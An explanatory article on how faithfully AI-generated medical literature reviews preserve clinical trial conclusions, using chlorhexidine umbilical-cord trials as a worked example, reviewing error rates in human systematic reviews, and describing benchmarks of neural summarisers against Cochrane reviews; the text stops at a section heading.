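# Do AI-generated medical literature reviews preserve the conclusions of clinical trials?

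## What a systematic review concludes and what a faithful summary must keep

An AI-generated medical literature review is an account of clinical research that a language model writes from trial reports, their abstracts or what it finds on the web. Clinicians already read such accounts. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, name Deep Research, Elicit and OpenEvidence among the tools in use. These tools are attractive because a systematic review takes a human team 67 weeks on average, according to a figure cited in the paper. The worry is that a generated review may change or omit something the trials reported. Checking for this requires knowing what the trials concluded, which is hard to establish.

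A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the studies that meet criteria set in advance. The studies that matter most here are randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. Cochrane, a non-profit with more than 30,000 volunteer clinician authors, publishes systematic reviews in a standard format, and most tests of AI summaries use one of these as the reference answer.

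Umbilical cord care in newborns is a good example because the trials are few and large, and at least four review teams have pooled the same three trials and got four different numbers.

### From the trial to the data table

Bacteria can enter a newborn's body through the cut stump of the umbilical cord, and infections cause about a third of newborn deaths worldwide. Between 2002 and 2009, three trials in Nepal, Bangladesh and Pakistan tested whether washing the stump with chlorhexidine, an inexpensive antiseptic, prevents some of those deaths. They compared it with dry cord care, which means keeping the stump clean and putting nothing on it. The trials included 54,624 babies, most of them born at home. The outcome of interest is neonatal mortality, or death within 28 days of birth.

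In Bangladesh, 22.5 of every 1,000 babies died after a single cleansing, compared with 28.3 with dry cord care. Dividing the first risk by the second gives a risk ratio (RR) of 0.80, or 20% fewer deaths. An RR of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval (CI), the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.65 to 0.98. It excludes 1, so researchers call the result statistically significant. The Nepalese RR of 0.76 suggests a slightly larger benefit, but its interval (0.55 to 1.04) includes 1. The Pakistani RR was 0.62 (0.45 to 0.85).

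Reviewers copy figures like these into a data table, usually with two people working independently, and they have to choose which comparison to record. The Bangladeshi trial had two chlorhexidine groups, or "arms". The RR of 0.80 is for babies whose cords health workers washed once, while the RR for babies whose cords were washed daily for a week was 0.94 (0.78 to 1.14). The Pakistani trial had four arms because it also tested handwashing, and its RR of 0.62 compares the two chlorhexidine arms, pooled, with the other two, pooled. The Guttmacher Institute's 2012 digest of both trials, *Application of Antiseptic to Umbilical Stump Reduces Risk of Neonatal Infection*, reports no reduction in deaths when each of these chlorhexidine arms is compared separately with dry cord care. A person or a program could therefore correctly copy either "no reduction" or "38% fewer deaths" from the Pakistani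 trial.

All three teams randomised clusters of villages or households rather than individual babies. Babies in the same cluster share birth attendants, water and customs, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand babies from all over the country. The extractor needs a confidence interval that allows for this. Sankar, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2016), in *Umbilical cord cleansing with chlorhexidine in neonates*, criticise an earlier review, which found an RR of 0.83, for not adjusting for clustering.

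A systematic review also assesses risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a trial's design or conduct have distorted its result. *The effect of umbilical cord cleansing with chlorhexidine on omphalitis* (Imdad, Mullany and colleagues, 2013) used Cochrane's standard checklist, which covers how the researchers generated the random sequence, whether anyone could foresee the next assignment, who knew which treatment a family had received, how much outcome data was missing, and whether the researchers reported every outcome they had planned to measure. Two of the three trials did not mask the treatment. That matters little for a count of deaths, but more for a field worker's judgement about redness around the navel, a sign of omphalitis (infection of the cord stump).

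The bigger concern is that some babies died before they could be enrolled. The Bangladeshi team enrolled babies at a home visit, and 397 died before that visit, compared with 770 after enrolment. Imdad and colleagues thought the trials were sound but conceded that counting every death might make the effect smaller.

### Pooling the three trials

Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of several results into one, gives precise results more weight than imprecise ones. The arithmetic takes place on a logarithmic scale. Halving a risk (RR 0.5) and doubling it (RR 2) are equally large effects, and only after taking logarithms do they lie equally far from "no difference". A confidence interval for an RR is also symmetrical on that scale, so its width gives back the standard error (SE), the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision:

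SE = (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) / 3.92

The 3.92 is twice 1.96 because a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Each trial's weight is 1/SE², the inverse of the estimate's variance, so statisticians call the method inverse-variance pooling.

| Trial | RR (95% CI) | ln RR | SE | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, single cleansing | 0.80 (0.65 to 0.98) | −0.223 | 0.105 | 91.2 | 54.6% |
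| Nepal | 0.76 (0.55 to 1.04) | −0.274 | 0.163 | 37.9 | 22.7% |
| Pakistan | 0.62 (0.45 to 0.85) | −0.478 | 0.162 | 38.0 | 22.7% |

The pooled value is the weighted average of the logarithms, (91.2 × −0.223 + 37.9 × −0.274 + 38.0 × −0.478) / 167.0, or −0.293. Its standard error is 1/√167.0, or 0.077. Converting back gives an RR of 0.75, or about a quarter fewer deaths, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.87. This interval is narrower than any single trial's.

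Counting significant trials can mislead, because significance depends on the size of a trial as well as on the effect of the treatment. Two of the three trials here are significant, which suggests that the evidence "mostly" favours chlorhexidine. But suppose another team had repeated the Nepalese trial and got exactly the same result, 0.76 (0.55 to 1.04). Neither of those two trials would be significant, yet pooling them would give 0.76 (0.61 to 0.95), a clear reduction. The count also depends on how the trials are divided. If each chlorhexidine arm is compared separately with dry cord care, only one of the five comparisons is significant, the single cleansing in Bangladesh, which would make the treatment look like a failure. Nor does a count give the size of the effect, which a clinician needs to weigh against cost and harm.

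Cochrane's 2015 review, *Chlorhexidine skin care for prevention of mortality and infection in neonates*, gives a higher pooled ratio than 0.75. Its figure for cord cleansing in the community is 0.81 (0.71 to 0.92), also from three trials. The difference most likely comes from the choice of arm in the Bangladesh trial. Using the daily-cleansing arm instead of the single-cleansing arm raises the pooled ratio from 0.75 to 0.82 (0.71 to 0.95). Merging the two arms gives about 24.6 deaths per 1,000 babies against 28.3, a ratio of 0.87, and brings the pooled ratio to roughly 0.8. Cochrane's figure is about what we would expect if the reviewers used both arms.

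The pooled result also depends on the statistical model. The calculation above uses a fixed-effect model, which assumes that chlorhexidine has the same true effect everywhere and that the trials differ only by chance. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary between places, which usually widens the interval and gives small trials relatively more weight. Imdad and colleagues used random effects, combined all the chlorhexidine arms, put the Nepalese babies washed with soap and water in the comparison group, and got 0.77 (0.63 to 0.94). Their I², a measure of how much of the variation between trials exceeds what chance would produce, was 50%. It is zero for the three results in the table above, so the apparent disagreement between the trials also depends partly on what the extractor copied.

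Sankar and colleagues counted all the babies in the randomised clusters, including those the field workers had reached too late. For the same three trials they got an RR of 0.86 (0.77 to 0.95), a smaller benefit than either Imdad and colleagues or Cochrane had found. When they added a small hospital trial, the fixed-effect result was 0.85 (0.76 to 0.95) and the random-effects result was 0.78 (0.61 to 1.0), so whether the reduction was statistically significant depended on the model.

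Large trials in Tanzania and Zambia have since reported results. *Postnatal interventions to support newborn survival* (Vaivada, Tam and colleagues, 2026) pools all five community trials, with 112,067 participants, and the interval around the pooled estimate includes no effect.

| Review | What the reviewers pooled | RR (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Imdad and colleagues, 2013 | three trials, all chlorhexidine arms, random effects | 0.77 (0.63 to 0.94) |
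| Cochrane, 2015 | three trials, cord cleansing against dry cord care | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.92) |
| Sankar and colleagues, 2016 | three trials, all babies in the randomised clusters | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.95) |
| Vaivada and colleagues, 2026 | five trials | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.05) |

These numbers are answers to slightly different questions, and none of them is a mistake. A summary that gives one of them without the middle column leaves out information.

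### From the pooled number to a sentence

A pooled RR doesn't show how certain the evidence behind it is, so reviewers use GRADE to rate that certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results across trials, patients or settings that differ from those in the review question, wide confidence intervals, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished.

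The certainty rating then determines the wording of the conclusion. The Cochrane review states that cord cleansing "reduces" deaths where the evidence is high-certainty. It uses "probably reduces" for infections in hospital births, where certainty is moderate, and "may" where certainty is low. These words are the only part of the sentence that conveys the appraisal of the evidence, so a paraphrase that drops "probably" changes the finding.

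GRADE still leaves room for judgement. Cochrane rated the evidence on cord cleansing and death as high, but Imdad and colleagues rated the evidence from the same three trials as moderate because the results varied. Vaivada and colleagues rated the evidence from the five-trial pool as low.

Even a careful review can go wrong in its concluding sentence. The Cochrane review's RR of 0.81 for cord care means 19% fewer deaths, but its concluding paragraph gives 12%. That sentence covers "skin or cord care", and the review also includes a trial of washing the whole skin, which made no difference to mortality (RR 1.03, 0.87 to 1.23). Pooling 0.81 with 1.03 gives about 0.88, so the 12% is probably an average over the two treatments. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Newborn deaths cut by cleaning umbilical stump with chlorhexidine, study finds* then reported the 12% as the effect of treating the cord.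 A journalist wrote this without a language model and copied the number accurately.

### Three things a summary can be faithful to

Discussions of AI accuracy tend to treat "faithful to the trial" as one standard. It covers at least three, and they can pull apart.

A summary can be faithful to what the trial measured. The Nepal trial found 24% fewer deaths with chlorhexidine (RR 0.76), with an interval from 45% fewer to 4% more. Such a summary would report fewer deaths with chlorhexidine and add that chance could account for the difference.

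An AI model can repeat a paper's conclusion accurately and still overstate its data. *Topical applications of chlorhexidine to the umbilical cord for prevention of omphalitis* (Mullany, Darmstadt and colleagues, 2006) states that early antisepsis "reduces local cord infections and overall neonatal mortality". The subgroup of babies enrolled in the first 24 hours gives the mortality claim some support, with an RR of 0.66 (0.46 to 0.95), but the main mortality result does not justify a verb as firm as "reduces".

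A summary can also be judged by whether it agrees with a careful review, which may rightly reach a different conclusion from the trial report. In a trial in Bangladesh, a single cord cleansing appeared to save lives and daily cleansing did not. The investigators suspected that the daily result reflected chance and too few babies, and they asked for studies to confirm that one cleansing is enough, because a single visit is much easier to organise. When Sankar and colleagues counted everyone in the randomised clusters, the effect of a single cleansing was no longer significant (0.86, 0.73 to 1.02), while that of repeated cleansing, pooled across trials, was (0.88, 0.78 to 0.99). They recommended daily application. They had good reason to recount, because randomisation makes groups comparable only if the analysis keeps everyone assigned to them. Their preference for daily treatment is less well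 supported, since its effect also loses significance under random effects (0.79, 0.59 to 1.06). Even so, a model that advised a health ministry to cleanse each cord once would match the trial report and contradict the review.

Anyone who builds a test has to choose among these. Polzak and colleagues chose agreement with the review. For each question, they also estimated the share of trials that would lead to the review's answer if read alone. Where that share is low, a model cannot match the review by repeating what each paper found.

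Agreement with a review is an imperfect standard because human reviewers make plenty of mistakes and reviews go out of date. Cochrane's *What are the benefits and risks of using antiseptics*, the plain-language account of a March 2026 update to a sister review, states that chlorhexidine "may reduce the risk of death" in low- and middle-income countries. The 2015 wording was "reduces", so an AI-generated summary that agreed perfectly with the 2015 review would now overstate the certainty of the evidence.

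Later trials do not simply replace earlier ones. Vaivada and colleagues, who advise on a model for planning health programmes, kept the old three-trial estimate of 0.77 for births in unclean home and community settings. They reasoned that the African trials had more births in clinics and cleaner conditions, whereas in two of the Asian trials most families put substances such as ash, mud or dung on the stump. WHO's guideline on postnatal care (2022) similarly recommends daily chlorhexidine only where such harmful applications are common. The setting is therefore part of the conclusion, because "chlorhexidine saves newborn lives" without it is a different claim with weaker support.

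### How a summary fails

A faithful summary agrees with its sources on the direction, size, certainty and scope of the findings, and leaves out nothing decisive. The cord trials provide an example of each kind of failure.

- Direction: a summary has chlorhexidine raising mortality by 23%, because the writer divided the risks the wrong way round (1/0.81 is 1.23).
- Size: Sankar and colleagues quote an earlier review's 23% reduction with an RR of 0.73 beside it, where 23% corresponds to 0.77.
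- Certainty: "reduces deaths" replaces "may reduce deaths".
- Scope: trials among mostly home births in South Asia become advice for every maternity ward.
- Wrong comparison: the 12% for skin and cord care together turns into the effect of cord care.
- Wrong time point: a summary gives the effect in the first week of life, when chlorhexidine protects most, as the effect over 28 days.
- Omission: the single cleansing in Bangladesh appears, and the disappointing daily arm of the same trial does not.
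- Unsupported addition: the summary has chlorhexidine working better than alcohol, which none of the three trials tested.

Several of these errors leave every number correct, so a checker who only compares the figures with the source would miss the omission, the change of scope and the dropped "may".

### Summarisers, retrieval systems and agents

The systems that write these summaries differ in how much of the reviewer's job they do. A summariser works on documents that someone else has chosen. It can misread them, pick the wrong trial arm or lose distinctions in their wording, but the omission of a trial it was never given is not its error. If it receives only abstracts, it also lacks the tables and flow charts that Sankar and colleagues used to account for the missing babies.

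A retrieval system searches a collection and passes what it finds to a language model. This adds selection errors. The system may miss a trial or retrieve the 2015 Cochrane review instead of the 2026 update. It may cut a passage so that a risk ratio is separated from the name of the trial arm it belongs to. It can also rank a news report above the review it describes, and in this case the news report attributes the 12% to the wrong treatment.

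An agent plans its own steps, runs searches, opens pages, extracts data and may write code to pool the results. It can make all the errors above, and each error carries into the next step. It can also find the published review and copy the answer, which makes it harder to test. Suppose an agent finds the three cord trials and enters the two Bangladeshi arms as separate trials, each with its own comparison group. The 10,008 babies who had dry cord care would then be counted twice. Reviewers avoid this by merging the arms first, as Sankar and colleagues did. The agent's pooled result would be 0.82 (0.73 to 0.92), with a narrower interval than the data justify. This is so close to Cochrane's 0.81 (0.71 to 0.92) that comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

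## How accurate human-written reviews are

When researchers grade summaries against a published review that contains a mistake, a summary that repeats the mistake scores higher than a correct one. Researchers measure how often human reviewers make mistakes by having a new team repeat a review or by checking the numbers in its data table against the trial reports.

### Ten reviews repeated by a second team

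In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of ten reviews published in November 2020, on treatments ranging from methadone to laser therapy. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, re-ran the database searches. Two other researchers read every article that the original reviewers had listed as included or excluded, decided which ones qualified, extracted the data and recalculated the first meta-analysis in each review. None of the four knew the original results until they had submitted their own. The team then tried to find the cause of each difference.

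One specialist's record count differed from the published count by more than 10% in 25 of 43 searches, and the other's did in 21. Their counts differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches. The likely causes included syntax errors, filters the reviewers hadn't reported, and databases that behave differently on different platforms. But a different count doesn't necessarily mean that anyone missed a trial, because most of the records a search retrieves are irrelevant.

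To pass the team's test, a new pooled estimate and the width of its confidence interval both had to be within 10% of the originals. The team measured ratios on the logarithmic scale, which makes the test strict. If the original risk ratio was 0.81, the new one had to be between about 0.79 and 0.83. Eight of the ten meta-analyses failed at first, and five still failed after the team corrected its own mistakes. The three reviews of the Asian cord-care trials (0.77, 0.81 and 0.86) would also fail this test against one another, although all three found significantly fewer deaths with chlorhexidine.

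Hamilton and colleagues therefore asked separately whether a reader would have drawn a different conclusion. They counted a change if the estimate switched direction or if it gained or lost statistical significance. This happened in one of the ten, because the replicators made the wrong decision about one study after nobody had told them about a limit on the length of follow-up. No conclusion changed after the corrections.

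That result is uncertain because it rests on only ten reviews, and the 95% confidence interval extends to 28%. Two of the ten results also depended on how the team handled estimated data. One lost significance when the team left out figures it had estimated from survival curves, and another reversed direction when the team added a study whose averages it had to estimate from medians. The reviews were unusually well documented, since only ten of 300 candidates met the entry requirements. The replicators also judged only articles that the first team had found, so they could not discover any trials it had missed.

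Hamilton and colleagues describe an earlier replication by Ford and colleagues (2010), who rechecked eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome and found that six of them had missed 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35. Correcting these errors reversed the statistical significance of four out of 16 meta-analyses. A careful repeat could therefore overturn close to none of the conclusions or as many as a quarter, depending on the reviews and on how much of the work the second team redoes.

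Pooling trial results causes few problems. In *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) recalculated 111 meta-analyses from the reviewers' own data. They matched 104 of them to within 10%, and no difference was large enough to alter the interpretation. Most problems arise earlier, when reviewers decide which trials qualify and which numbers to copy.

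### Errors and choices in the data table

Trials often measure the same thing, such as pain, on different scales. To pool the results, reviewers divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. This gives the standardised mean difference (SMD). Many common treatments have an SMD of 0.1 to 0.5 compared with placebo.

In a 2007 JAMA study, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues checked 27 meta-analyses that used standardized mean differences (SMDs) by recalculating the results of two randomly chosen trials from each. In 17 of the 27 (63%), at least one of the two trials contained an error. In ten (37%), the error changed a trial's SMD by at least 0.1, which is as large as the entire effect of some treatments. When the team re-extracted the data from every trial in those ten, they found that seven of the pooled results were also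 wrong.

Two careful people can also copy different numbers from the same trial report without either being wrong. For *Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales*, Tendal, Higgins and colleagues (2009) gave five experienced methodologists and five PhD students the same 45 trial reports and the protocols of the ten Cochrane reviews that had used them. Working alone, any two people agreed to within 0.1 on 53% of the trial results but only 31% of the pooled results. Experience made little difference to agreement on the pooled results (33% among the methodologists, 27% among the students).

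Many of the disagreements came from choices the protocols left open. One protocol asked for "long term" results, meaning after more than 26 weeks. One of its two trials reported two time points and the other three. Between them, the ten extractors used all of these, each with a plausible reason. Another trial report gave no standard deviations. All five students left that trial out, while the five methodologists estimated the missing figure in five different ways, producing SMDs from −1.82 to 0.34, a range from a very large effect in one direction to a modest one in the other. Of the 100 pooled results, 14 led to a different conclusion from the published one. In a real review, two extractors would have compared notes and caught some of this, but Tendal and colleagues expected that different pairs would still disagree considerably.

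Reviews of side effects are especially vulnerable to data errors because side effects are often rare. If two patients die in one group and one dies in another group of the same size, the risk ratio is 2, and miscounting a single death can change it to 1. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked the data for 10,386 trials in 201 reviews of side effects and could not reproduce the figures for 1,762 trials (17%). One such trial can affect a whole review, and 67% of the meta-analyses and 85% of the reviews contained at least one.

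| Type of error | Share of the 1,762 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 49.2% | 482 patients with heart failure, where the trial reported 68; the 482 had stopped treatment because of toxicity |
| Untraceable number | 29.9% | 9 and 17 patients with heart failure, from a trial that reported only 14 cardiac events in total |
| Assumed zero | 12.5% | no severe infections, for a trial that did not report severe infection |
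| Wrong set of trials | 6.5% | two papers about one trial, entered as two trials |
| Swapped groups | 1.9% | groups of 55 and 53 patients, entered as 53 and 55 |

Untraceable numbers may still be right, so the rate of outright mistakes is probably below 17%. Xu and colleagues then re-ran 288 meta-analyses whose errors they could correct. Nineteen (6.6%) gained or lost statistical significance and ten (3.5%) changed direction. These counts leave out some large changes. In one meta-analysis, the odds ratio, a measure similar to the risk ratio, rose from 1.21 to 3.24 after correction. Both values are statistically significant and in the same direction, so this would not count as a changed conclusion under Hamilton and colleagues' definition.

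A single review can be much less accurate than average. *Inflated effect estimates for vitamin D supplementation* (2024) is a reanalysis of a meta-analysis by Han and colleagues, who had miscalculated effect sizes and counted one placebo group twice. After both errors were corrected, a statistically significant benefit became much smaller and was no longer significant.

### Misquotation and spin

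People also make mistakes when they describe results in prose. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers checked about 32,000 referenced claims in medical papers against their sources. They found that 16.9% of the claims were wrong and 8.0% were seriously wrong, with no improvement since the 1980s. A typical minor error is writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A serious error is a firm statement about a disease that the cited paper never mentions. The 16.9% also includes claims that cite a review instead of the original study, which many readers would forgive. Few of the 46 studies covered review articles, so the rate in systematic reviews may differ.

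Specialists in data extraction make these errors too. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, misapply Gøtzsche's 63% to errors larger than 0.1, for which the correct figure is 37%. They also report that single extraction produced more errors than double extraction by a "risk difference" of 21.7%, which would mean about 22 extra errors per hundred items. But Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues (2006) had reported a relative difference in *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction*. The underlying error rates were 17.7% and 14.5%, or about three extra errors per hundred, as quoted by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*.

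Spin is wording that makes a treatment look better than its results show, and estimates of how often it occurs in reviews vary widely. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* found it in 7.9% of 114 abstracts, and *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Melanoma Therapies* found it in 38% of 200. *Three in every four systematic reviews and meta‐analyses* (Gottardi, Chalmers and colleagues, 2025) found it in most abstracts on a type of knee ligament surgery. *Spin and reporting bias in the use of platelet-rich plasma* (2025) found it in all 79 reviews it examined of a treatment for knee arthritis.

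Part of this range comes from different definitions of spin. The neuropathy count covers only the nine most severe types, whereas the arthritis count includes lapses such as not mentioning a wide confidence interval. But 67 of the 79 arthritis reviews also claimed a benefit despite a high risk of bias in the underlying studies, which is serious by any definition. A test that uses abstracts like these as reference answers would penalise a model for being suitably cautious.

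### Why a mismatch rate is not an error rate

When a model and a review disagree, the model may be wrong. But the cord-care reviews show that the review may also be wrong or out of date, or that each may be based on a different but defensible selection of results.

Suppose a model is tested on yes-or-no questions with a review as the answer key, and that the review is wrong on 5% of them and the model on 10%, independently of each other. The model alone is wrong on 9.5% of the questions (0.10 × 0.95) and the review alone on 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). They disagree on 14%, so the test overstates the model's error rate by two-fifths, and about a third of the mismatches come from errors in the review. A perfect model would score 95%, while a model that had memorised the review, including its mistakes, would score 100%.

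With real data the distortion can be larger. Hamilton and colleagues found 27 discrepancies between their own extracted data and the original reviewers'. Nine were trivial differences between software packages, seven came from reading values off graphs, seven arose because the reviewers hadn't stated how they chose among several results, and one remained unexplained. Only three were mistakes by the original reviewers, so counting all 27 as reviewer errors would have overstated the number ninefold.

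### What better reference answers cost

The standard safeguard is independent dual extraction, in which two people extract the same data separately and then resolve their differences. Zhu and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students. Students working alone made errors in 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the non-drug trials. After pairs of students compared their answers, errors remained in 45% and 40%. Extracting ten trials took one student about 1.3 hours, and the comparison took each pair another 27 minutes, so the paired method required about 3.5 hours of labour. Two people can therefore agree on a wrong number, although experienced reviewers would probably make fewer errors than these students.

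A faster alternative is for one person to extract the data and a second to check it. Buscemi and colleagues compared this method with full dual extraction, which explains why they found such a small gap in error rates (17.7% against 14.5%). The faster method took about 36% less time, and the pooled effects hardly differed for most outcomes. A published review's claim of dual extraction is also little guarantee of accuracy. Of the 201 reviews that Xu and colleagues checked, 167 reported two extractors, and the analysis found no clear link between duplicate extraction or checking and fewer errors, although it was too imprecise to rule one out.

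Adjudication goes further by having experts return to the trial reports for each disagreement and decide which answer is right, ideally without knowing which came from the model. This takes experts' time and sometimes requires information that only the original reviewers have. When Nguyen and colleagues asked 118 review authors for data or code, 22 sent some, after an average of 37 days. Adjudicators also need to check a sample of the agreements to find mistakes that the model and the review share.

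It also helps to measure how often humans agree with one another on the same task. Two people match each other's pooled SMDs only 31% of the time, so a model that matched 40% of published ones would not look poor by comparison. Tendal and colleagues needed ten people and a week of work to get that baseline for ten meta-analyses. Some AI studies include a human comparison: Polzak and colleagues put benchmark questions to clinicians, and the developers of otto-SR, an automated reviewing system, scored human extractors. But when humans disagree this much, agreeing as often as they do is a low standard, and agreement doesn't show who is right.

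### The dispute over the gold standard

Polzak and colleagues treat Cochrane's conclusions as the answers a model should reach, and there is a good case for doing so. Clinicians act on conclusions, the reviewers wrote them without any model in mind, and a researcher can score hundreds of answers without hiring a panel of experts. The known errors in Cochrane reviews also seem to have limited effects. Xu and colleagues cite a check of 34 Cochrane reviews that found data extraction errors in 20, but Mathes and colleagues report that the checkers judged that none of the errors affected a review's conclusions.

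Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, would judge the process instead. In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), a short item in a managed care journal, he argues that people already tolerate some error when humans do all the work, and that a transparent, well-documented process can reasonably serve as the gold standard. Cochrane's *Collecting data* (2024), a chapter of its handbook for reviewers, lends him some support by requiring transparent methods for choosing data, designed to minimise bias and human error. Trust in Cochrane's conclusions therefore already depends partly on how its reviewers reached them. A record of the process can also expose mistakes that a comparison of results would miss, such as the double-counted babies in the cord-care example.

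A documented process can still produce a wrong answer, and the documentation helps only if someone reads it. Hamilton and colleagues selected reviews for their thorough reporting, yet half of the meta-analyses failed the 10% test. Shi's point about tolerance also needs a number, because human error rates depend heavily on the task, and a reader who accepts a 3% difference in a pooled estimate may not accept a reversed conclusion.

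Cochrane's conclusions are probably accurate enough for ranking AI systems, because a wrong reference answer lowers every system's score equally unless one of them had access to the review. But researchers can't use them to measure how often a system is wrong, or whether it is more accurate than human reviewers, until someone has examined the cases where the system and Cochrane disagree and determined which answer is correct.

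## The first neural summarisers tested on Cochrane reviews

Researchers began testing neural summarisers on Cochrane reviews in 2020. The error rates they measured up to 2024 are a poor guide to current tools, because the models were far weaker than those clinicians use in 2026. The methods and the difficulties of grading are still relevant.

### Training on Cochrane's conclusions

A Cochrane review is a convenient training example because it lists its trials and its abstract ends with a short "Authors' conclusions" section. Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, collected 4,528 reviews with an average of ten trials each. They trained BART, a neural network that turns one text into another, to write the conclusion from the trials' titles and abstracts. BART accepted at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) as input. Ten trial abstracts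 come to about 2,450 words, so for a typical review the model received less than half of the text.

A doctor then rated 100 summaries from each of five versions of the system. Depending on the version, 88 to 97 of the 100 were fluent, but only 34 to 54 agreed moderately or strongly with Cochrane's findings. In the best version, other programs first marked the passages describing the patients, treatments, outcomes and main result. One summary stated that inhaled antibiotics "are effective" against a lung infection in cystic fibrosis, where Cochrane had written that they "probably" improve lung function.

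The team tried three medically trained raters and rejected two, who gave high marks even to summaries that plainly contradicted the review. The range of 34 to 54 comes from the third, who was a strict grader. On a later batch, one of the researchers, also a doctor, gave factual accuracy scores 1.62 points higher than this rater's on a five-point scale, and the two agreed little more often than chance. They often disagreed when a review found no reliable evidence but some sign of a benefit, and the summary mentioned only the lack of evidence.

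Wallace and colleagues did not report how often the direction of effect was wrong. DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) did so in *MS2*, using a much larger dataset of 20,000 reviews and 470,000 studies from across the medical literature. Human annotators compared 133 generated summaries with the reviews' own conclusions and found that the direction matched in 67. A program that always reported a positive effect would have done better, because the treatment had a positive effect in 82 of the 133 reviews.

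The model's summaries reversed the direction of effect for only one of the 89 reviews that had found a positive or negative effect. The model did much worse when the reviewers had found too little evidence to decide. Its summaries reported a positive effect for 19 of those 39 reviews and correctly described the evidence as insufficient for only five.

A prototype tool built on these models had similar problems. The tool, described in *Automatically Summarizing Evidence from Clinical Trials* (Ramprasad and Marshall, 2023), finds trials on a question, ranks them by size and estimated quality, and summarises the top ones. Its summaries were fluent and relevant, but they contained unsupported statements so often that the developers judged the tool unfit for medical use.

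### Testing whether a summary follows the evidence

A generated summary can match a review by luck, or because the model has learned which conclusions are common. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, looked for a way to tell whether a model was actually combining the results of its trials. Their dataset had about 2,600 Cochrane reviews covering 16,500 trials, and the systems ranged from small networks trained on such reviews to GPT-4, which received instructions and one example. The test had four steps:

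1. The system writes a conclusion from the trial abstracts.
2. RobotReviewer, a program that classifies text about trials, determines whether the conclusion reports a significant effect.
3. The researchers compare this answer with the review's meta-analysis, counting a pooled result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05.
4. They change the order of the trials, or remove some of them, and repeat the first three steps.

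Accuracy alone is misleading here because only 31% to 35% of the reviews had a significant pooled result. A program that always answered "no significant effect" would be right 65% to 69% of the time. The researchers therefore also reported a macro-averaged F1 score. For each of the two answers, F1 combines how often the system was right when it gave that answer with how often it gave that answer when it should have. The macro average is the mean of the two F1 scores. It ranges from 0 to 1, and always answering "no significant effect" would score only about 0.4.

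| System | F1, original trials | F1, some trials removed | F1, best of several drafts | Reviews with no answer in the best-of-several test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 0.511 | 0.653 | 45% |
| Pegasus | 0.568 | 0.452 | 0.633 | 36% |
| Flan-T5-Base | 0.538 | 0.482 | 0.660 | 36% |
| PRIMERA | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.617 | 28% |
| LED | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.625 | 36% |
| Cochrane's own conclusions | 0.577 | – | – | – |

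GPT-4 scored higher than the Cochrane reviewers, but this doesn't mean it was better at combining evidence. RobotReviewer has trouble with cautious wording, so a test like this can penalise the hedging that a good review needs. In a review of ibuprofen for children's migraine, the pooled result was significant and the reviewers wrote that "low quality evidence" from two small trials showed an apparent improvement, but RobotReviewer classified this as no significant effect. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did well because it tended to open by stating directly whether the treatment worked, which is easier to classify.

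The order of the trials should not affect a summary's conclusion. The three cord-care trials give a pooled risk ratio of 0.75 whether the Nepal or the Pakistan trial comes first. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled each set of trials 100 times (ten times for GPT-4, on 100 sets, to save money) and recorded how often the summary reported a significant effect. A system that ignored order would report one for a given set either every time or never. Many of the systems reached different conclusions when the same trials were reordered. GPT-4 was more consistent than most, as was an older system called PlanSum. But PlanSum's F1 on the original trials was 0.414, about the same as that of a program that never reports an effect, which would also be perfectly consistent.

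A summary's conclusion should depend on the mix of trials it covers. The researchers took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed enough trials from each to make a significant pooled result non-significant, or the reverse. Removing the Bangladeshi and Pakistani cord-care trials, for example, would leave only the Nepalese result of 0.76 (0.55 to 1.04), so a summary should no longer report a clear reduction in deaths.

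GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64% to 53% on these altered sets, and its F1 from 0.628 to 0.511. PRIMERA and LED scored slightly higher than before, but still poorly. Some of GPT-4's drop may have come from the choice of reviews, since conflicting trials are probably harder to summarise even with none removed. DeYoung and colleagues also suggest that models may have memorised the original conclusions during training, which would help only when the evidence was unchanged.

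The test is also fairly coarse. In the cord-care example, the best estimate barely changes (0.75 to 0.76) while the interval widens. A summary that said "probably reduces deaths" both times would be defensible, but it would fail one of the two comparisons. The researchers ran a finer version with film reviews, where they could measure how positive each summary was on a continuous scale. They deleted positive or negative reviews in steps of 10%. Most systems' summaries shifted less than the reviews, and tended to jump between favourable and unfavourable with little in between. The correlation between how positive GPT-4's summaries were and the balance of reviews was 0.90 on the full sets and 0.68 on the altered ones.

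### Choosing among several drafts

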